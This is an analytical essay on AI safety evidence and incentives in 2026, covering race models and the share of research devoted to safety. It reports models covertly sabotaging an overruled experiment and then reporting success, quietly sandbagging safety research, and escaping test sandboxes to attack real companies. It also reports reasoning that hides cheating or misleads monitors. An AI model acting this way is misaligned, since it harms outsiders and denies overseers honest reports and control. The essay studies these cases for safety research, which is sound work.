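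This is the best evidence so far about a default in which developers do their other safety work but don't fix the environments that reward cheating. It probably exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic chose faulty environments, while a careless company would have a mixture of sound and faulty ones. But it is also more worrying than the percentage suggests, because the variant seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious score to win, so an ordinary audit could easily have passed it.

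### When a safety measure only appears to work

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether developers could inoculate a model ahead of training they might not control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. By every check they made, the model accepted this view, speaking well of reward hacking even under hostile questioning.

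Then the researchers taught the model to cheat. On a combined scale where higher means more misaligned, the four runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them had ended between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the runs with the documents would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126. So the intended safety measure made the model more misaligned, even though it had seemed to work, judging by the model's own statements.

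Google had a similar experience with models' written reasoning. Reading this reasoning helps developers catch bad plans, but if training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop writing about its plans without giving them up. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google therefore tries to avoid such penalties, but one training run applied them by accident.

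Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that language about cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of cheating in its finished work became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the amount of cheating, a model that cheated 100 times at the start would have cheated about 126 times at the end, and the number of cheats it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved.

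In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. This was a small run that played no part in any product, and the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But it shows that correcting a model can leave a fault in place while removing the evidence of it.

### Does good behaviour carry over to teams?

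Developers train and test models mainly one at a time, but increasingly use them in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each made up of a manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even if the program treated only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per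 patient.

The teams usually did worse on saving lives. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so stronger models don't consistently make worse teams. Neither a good result for a single agent nor a good result for a team on a different task predicts how a team will behave.

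Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on its own part, so teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it was sending sick patients home, or to fix the problem if they did notice. These three steps statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task.

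Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only sometimes. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis detection rate by about 26 percentage points on average. A safety specification written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32, compared with 24 for using one agent instead of a team.

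These measures take little effort, and the comparison shows how much can depend on giving somebody the job. But "safer" here means spending more to miss fewer patients. Since no program could meet the aims for both spending and missed patients, choosing the cheaper one isn't clearly an alignment failure. The experiments also used only Claude models, so teams built from other companies' models may behave differently.

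### Are newer models better behaved?

Developers have put more work into safety as models have become more capable, so one way to judge the current approach is to give successive models the same tests. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test. But the company had been working on that specific problem, and the test was well known.

The two tests that Anthropic built in 2026 gave more mixed results. One measures how often a model does something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, during a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. In the other, the model can complete a software task only by escaping its sandbox, the sealed-off area where it is supposed to work.

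| Claude model, roughly oldest first | Severely harmful act | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have fallen a great deal, except in Mythos 5, but severely harmful acts have not. Mythos 5.1 commits them far less often than Mythos 5 did, but more often than Opus 4.6. A more capable model may find more ways to do harm, so the trend could be flat because the extra safety work offset that added risk. The table can't separate the two effects, because safety effort and capability rose together.

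The drop in biased reasoning is better evidence of progress. Average scores were between about 4.5 and 5.9 for most Claude 4 models, but 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wasn't closely tracking this fault while it trained those models, so it can't have trained them to do well on the measure. Work on other problems seems to have reduced this one too.

All these figures come from the company that makes the models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) compares models from six developers, though it is still partly by Anthropic staff. In one scenario, a model working at a fictional AI lab has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of them, for example by replacing the data the experiment depended on and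 then reporting a success. One other model interfered secretly, in a single run. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, although most of them often blocked or changed the experiment and told the team.

Four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, interfered openly in 8, 13, 2 and 5 runs out of 20 each. The rate didn't fall steadily, and samples of 20 are too small to show that 5 is worse than 2. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because they developed the scenario by trying it out on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low score may have a weak point that they didn't look for.

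Developers have made real progress on the faults they know about, but a new model can have unexpected faults that the previous one didn't. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no tendency to do this.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The programmer Willison (2026) explains on his blog that the models were taking a hacking test and looking for the answers. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* cites a Reuters report that the activity had gone on for a week before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI described the model responsible as an internal prototype that it had never intended to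 release.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the company had asked Claude to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. Fifteen outside systems ran it in less than an hour, and Mythos 5 used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it identified the target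 as real.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It revised that judgment in September. By then it had found a fourth case, and a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious. It had also replayed the incidents from particular moments, changing what the model saw.

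Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the research model in the July account decided to stop. But when researchers replayed that moment repeatedly, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so about 14% of the time. Mythos 5 continued its attack despite added signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the researchers made this unmistakable.

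Opus 4.7 responded better. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed that and assumed it had permission. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero, so adding one sentence to the instructions might have prevented the attack by this model.

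The models had all been through safety training, so the incidents are evidence of what happens with current safety work, not without it. But the models lacked the protective filters that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic later tested those filters and found that the ones designed to block hacking would have stopped all three of the original incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A model's reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor, as well as leave out a fault as it did in Google's accident.

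These models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas researchers usually worry that models will recognise a test and behave better. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models did something severely harmful only after concluding that some or all of the situation was fake. They were right, so the 33% figure for Mythos 5.1 may overstate the harm it would do to real people. But a model that will cause harm in a simulation is safe only if it can reliably tell when it is in one, and Mythos 5 wrongly believed for hours that it was in a simulation.

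None of the models showed any aim beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it going. This behavior looks much more like reckless persistence than the bid for power that pessimists fear. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, which fits Cotra's account of models that learn to satisfy their judges.

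There were four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but in nearly all of those transcripts the model had no open route to the internet and no impossible task to complete, so this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it can. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Its tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious because they never included a hacking exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution.

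## Will competition and customers make AI companies invest enough in safety?

AI companies probably often have to choose between more safety training and a more usable product, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The more usable product brings in money within weeks, while the extra training mostly prevents harm to other people.

A safety measure can be worth far more to the world than to the company paying for it. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a worldwide disaster by one in 1,000, and the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output. The measure would be worth $100 billion to the world. In September, OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so as investors they should pay at most $1.4 billion for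 the measure. If it costs $5 billion, they won't buy it, even though it is worth twenty times that to the world.

The harm from an AI disaster would be an externality, like the harm from leaded petrol. AI executives have one motive to invest in safety that petrol executives lacked, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. But that motive only applies to disasters they believe could happen, and each company controls only part of the risk.

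A company that takes more care may also lose its lead. In an analysis quoted by Willison, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes that AI companies earn back much of the huge cost of training in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts five months and rivals keep to their own schedules, one extra month of testing uses up a fifth of it.

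### A race between two firms

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple model. Each firm has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. With probability *s* the AI succeeds and the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. A firm that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

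Suppose two firms are competing, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither firm knows how skilled it or its rival is. If both take full care, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one firm then reduces its care by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. But taking less care also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The firm therefore gains overall by taking less care, and its rival has the same incentive.

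The firms stop cutting care when it has fallen to 0.5. A win is then worth 0.5, so a firm would gain 0.005 from a further cut and lose 0.005. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both had been careful.

In general the firms settle at

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

where *n* is the number of firms, or at full care if the formula gives more than 1. Five firms would choose a care of only 0.2, which makes disaster 80% likely. A firm that wins one race in five seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while a little extra speed helps it as much as before. Skill works the other way. If µ is 2, differences in skill usually decide the race, so cutting corners gains little. Two firms then take full care, and five choose 0.4. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling µ.

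Surprisingly, the firms become less careful if they know each other's skill. The leader then takes only as much care as it can while staying ahead. With two firms and the original numbers, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. AI companies are closer to this case, because public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead.

The formula suggests remedies other than safety research, such as merging rivals or giving them a stake in each other's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a binding promise to give away much of any extremely large profit, which would make winning less attractive.

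But the model assumes that being careful only puts a firm at a disadvantage. If careful firms also make better products, they face less pressure to cut corners. The model also treats development as a single race, though AI companies compete over one release after another and can respond to what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a repeated version on people, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Players' appetite for risk only partly explained their unsafe choices, as they also fell into early habits, reacted to their opponents and feared being left behind. A laboratory game is very different from running a company, but the experiment suggests that a race can make ordinary, cautious people take risks.

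### What happens when labs divide their resources

Newer work assumes that safety and speed compete for money, staff and computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn consider an industry with a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers. Dividing that pool among more firms moves resources towards speed, so more competition can reduce safety.

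Making safety cheaper can fail to fix this, as Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager showed in 2023. Compute is useful for both safety and performance, so a fall in its price makes both cheaper. In their model of evenly matched firms, the fall increases the danger if performance improves faster than safety as firms use more compute. A firm may respond to cheaper safety by taking more risk, like a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. They also found that subsidising a firm that was only slightly more cautious than its rivals often made the outcome worse.

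*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a race among three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Slowing down helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. But reaching the more advanced AI early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's value.

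Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. If the labs acted as one company, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, which just covers the cost of waiting. (The percentages here refer to cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.) A racing lab requires

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

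*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting. A racing lab takes into account only a third of the danger its speed creates, which triples the 0.25%. The other 7.5% comes from the prize. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The next table gives some results.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
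|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race, but each must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab almost stops, two race | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures depend on assumed inputs, so they don't measure how dangerous the real race is. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the race instead has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the common rule lowers that to about 4%, so coordination prevents 21 percentage points of risk rather than 69. The common rule in the table also stretches an 18-month transition to 69 months, which is close to a halt. If nobody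 will accept more than a year of delay, the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The comparison between rows is more useful. Making every lab spend five times as much on safety reduces the danger, but the labs use some of that extra safety to race harder. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would leave only a 4% risk. So the value of safety effort depends heavily on whether anything restrains the race.

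### What customers and courts pay for

Gan assumes that labs earn nothing from serving customers well, which leaves out the main commercial reason to care about safety. Customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes their database, and the research that prevents this may also help prevent something worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, granted in a January essay that learning to steer models has some commercial benefit, though in the passage Lockwood quotes, he expected the race to make it harder to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic tried to start a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety.

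Anthropic's success is some evidence that competition and customers can make AI companies invest enough in safety. Karpf, a critic of the company, describes it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as winning the commercial race, with two profitable quarters in a row. A fairly careful company can evidently attract customers, though they may have chosen Anthropic for its models' coding skills.

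Reward hacking is probably the optimists' best example. Customers hate code that only appears to work, so a company has a commercial reason to stop its models from cheating on programming tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that such cheating can lead to worse behaviour, so fixing the commercial problem can also reduce the more dangerous one. The market will provide more safety on its own if dangerous faults often share a cause with faults that annoy customers.

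But customers mostly pay to avoid harm that they suffer themselves and can notice. Some customers, such as fraudsters, want a model that helps them do harm. A business may like an agent that finishes every job without asking questions, and change its mind only when the agent attacks somebody else's server. Customers also can't compare companies on rare faults. If one company's model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster this year and another's has a one in 1,000 chance, both companies will almost certainly finish the year without one.

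Fear of scandal gives a company reason to avoid harming outsiders, provided that the public can trace the harm to its product. The risk of being sued gives it more reason. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Such suits give a company good reason to protect teenagers, because the victims are known and the company can afford to pay. Lawsuits would do much less to prevent a pandemic that a terrorist planned with help from several models, because it might be impossible to show which model mattered and no company could pay for the damage. There is probably nobody to sue if people slowly lose influence to AI systems that they chose to use, and nobody could collect damages after a complete loss of control over AI.

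### Do richer societies buy more safety?

People also pay for safety through their governments, and they tend to want more of it as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell base a theory on this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper with versions from 2024 and 2026. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy the money they already have matters more.

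For example, suppose a person's wellbeing is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is her consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. When *c* is 2, she would give up about 1% of her consumption to remove a 1% chance of dying. When *c* is 11, she would give up about 9%. A society of such people spends a growing share of its income on safety as it gets richer. Technology may therefore make life more dangerous for a while and then safer, as pollution has often risen and then fallen in countries that grew rich. Faster growth can then reduce the total risk, because the society spends fewer years in the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when speed is dangerous in itself.

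AI may well fall under both exceptions. A rich person can buy a safer car on her own, but she needs a government to make the AI industry safer. The theory describes what a society would want to spend on safety, which its companies won't spend unprompted because of the externality. In Gan's model, delay reduces risk because safety researchers need months to learn. If they learned nothing in that time, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger. So the disagreement is largely about whether safety comes from wealth or from time. If AI goes from automating engineers to surpassing every expert in 18 months, governments will have little chance to turn new wealth into protection.

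American politics shows some of the demand the theory predicts. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the elections.

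### How companies behaved in 2025 and 2026

If the race models are right, we should expect companies to abandon promises to slow down alone, as several have done. OpenAI rewrote its safety policy in April 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems came close to specified dangers, and that some of them cited competitors. The reviewers particularly wanted Anthropic to restore the commitments on pausing that it had softened in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can have honest reasons to revise a pledge, since they wrote the early ones before anyone knew how to measure the dangers. But that doesn't explain a clause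 about rivals, because what rivals do doesn't change how dangerous a company's own model is.

For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one.

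The Future of Life Institute's grades by subject give a rough test of which harms companies have a reason to prevent. Anthropic got a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. We'd expect this if customers and courts drive most safety work, but preventing extinction is also a harder problem that nobody has solved. The graders may also be stricter about existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action and that its panel includes Stuart Russell and other critics of the industry. The four companies that ignored the institute's survey also came in the last four places, so some of their low marks may be due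 to not responding.

The evidence from model releases is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. This restriction was voluntary and presumably expensive, and it protected people who weren't customers. But Anthropic would also have been easy to blame for a wave of hacking with Claude. Later restrictions came from the US government. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how government action led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and released it to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

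Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Yet Basu describes a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. The pause is evidence that companies change their behaviour when an incident threatens their reputation. But it came after the break-in, just as companies in the history of boilers and aircraft often acted after an accident.

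### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several founders of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but they didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

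Others wanted the companies to start at once. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Verification is essential because, in Gan's model, each lab would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh likewise find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their systems can do.

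Amodei's September essay went further than the employees had. He argued that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Karpf reports that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably.

The agreement that followed was much weaker. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work, which Gan's model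 can't measure. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Lawyers have warned that this could raise competition-law problems, since agreements between rivals to hold back may be illegal.

In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with principles for legislation. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed the kind of limit the accord lacks. Labs would agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

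A single number would be easy to write into an agreement, but companies could work around it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. If Hubinger is right about long real-world tasks, some of that reinforcement learning could be the most dangerous kind of training. Still, the two companies were now arguing about how to measure a limit, which is much further than the accord went.

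### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of asking for rules to keep out competitors. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Rules can protect a dominant company, because a company worth a trillion dollars can easily pay for tests that would bankrupt a start-up, and a cap on capabilities could keep the current leader ahead. Karpf concludes that the leader is the last company that should set the pace.

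Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, adds to the suspicion because these models are cheap competition. Willison notes that the company did not sign a July letter supporting them and that Amodei wanted a crackdown on large-scale "distillation", or training a model on a rival's outputs. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that he worried about authoritarian governments and terrorists. Gan's model gives the critics some support, because in it, if every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But the model includes neither foreign rivals nor terrorists, so it doesn't show whether openness would be safer overall.

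If slowing down served only the leader, its rivals should have objected, but Altman and Musk didn't. That isn't conclusive, because a company that is behind may welcome the chance to catch up. The leader would also lose a lot of revenue if it had to delay its best model. The more practical reply is to let somebody else decide. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the choice should be made through democratic processes, not by "any one lab, company, or special interest group". OpenAI's proposal would be more convincing if Brockman hadn't helped fund a campaign against regulation a year earlier. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and legislators can write rules that exempt small companies.

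Among the complaints collected in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), a harder one to answer is that the labs are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The race models don't support the usual answer, that one company can't achieve anything alone. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% when one of the three labs almost stops. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with µ and *e* equal to 1 and nobody's skill known, going from three firms to two cuts the chance from 67% to 50%. A common rule would reduce the risk far more, but the 17 or 18 percentage points that one company can remove in these models is still a great deal.

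A better defence is that some companies are more careful than others, whereas in both models they start out alike. If the most careful lab drops out, less careful ones will build the most advanced AI and have more say over the rules. Anthropic has relied on this argument since its founding, and it is reasonable as long as Anthropic is more careful than the others. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, and any company that weakens a pledge because of its rivals can make a version of it.

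## What share of published AI research is about safety?

AI companies' incentives suggest that they will underinvest in safety, but we can't tell from those incentives how much safety work people actually do. Published papers are the easiest part of that work to count. Recent counts put safety at between 2% and 12.5% of AI research. They differ mostly because they covered different papers and used different definitions of "safety".

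The best-known figure is 2%, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) put the share at 2% worldwide, 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese ones. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over those years, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

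ETO's latest data, for 2019 to 2024, imply a slightly higher share. Its *AI Safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of all AI safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, so safety would be just under 3%. Researchers published more than three times as many articles on AI in medicine as on AI safety.

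Safety's share has risen much faster at the leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers that three of them (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. Of these, 2,328 (4.2%) were about safety.

| Conference year | Share about safety | Number about safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
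| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found nearly the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it exceeded the share about ethics for the first time. The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same papers, use similar definitions and both rely on DeepSeek's language models.

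Two broader counts give higher figures. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers (12.5%) from five leading companies and six American universities as safety and reliability research. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the share was 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness. These papers made up about 8% of the total at each of four general AI conferences in 2025.

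| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles of every kind, 2017–2022 and later updates | Making AI work as intended in real use, including robustness, explainability and bias, but not most privacy or policy work | Classifier trained to imitate staff judgments | About 2%, or nearly 3% for 2019–2024 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026 | Misalignment and risks from the most capable models | Language model reads title and abstract | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
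| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Nearly the same | Language model reads title and abstract, then rereads likely candidates | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2019–2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Keyword search | About 8% at general conferences |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, January 2020–March 2025 | Anything that reduces harm or improves reliability, before or after release | Language model | 12.5% |

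### Why the counts disagree

ETO uses a broader definition of safety than the conference counts but finds a smaller share, because it divides by all AI research, including a vast number of applied papers in fields such as medicine, and because much of its data predates the recent rise. From 2019 to 2022, only 0.7% of papers at the three machine-learning conferences were about safety on the narrow definition, well below ETO's 2%.

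ETO built its classifier by labelling sample articles and writing rules to predict those labels, keeping only rules that were right at least 74% of the time. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, a paper on bias in a credit-scoring system would normally count as safety research, but one on how widespread AI might destabilise governments would not. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about people losing influence to AI, would therefore probably not count.

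Stanford HAI's result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because its 8% share has been flat since 2019. In Silva and Oduro's data, by contrast, safety and ethics papers together rose from 5% of the total in 2020 to 12% in 2025. Stanford's keyword search found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025. The count that used a language model found 744 that year at just three of those conferences, even with a narrower definition, so the keyword search probably missed many papers. For example, a paper on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, may not use any of the older vocabulary.

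To check for the language model's mistakes, Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat part of the work. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal or a side note. One of the researchers judged 34 of these disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. This check doesn't catch papers that both models got wrong, but errors of the size it found couldn't explain a thirteenfold rise in share.

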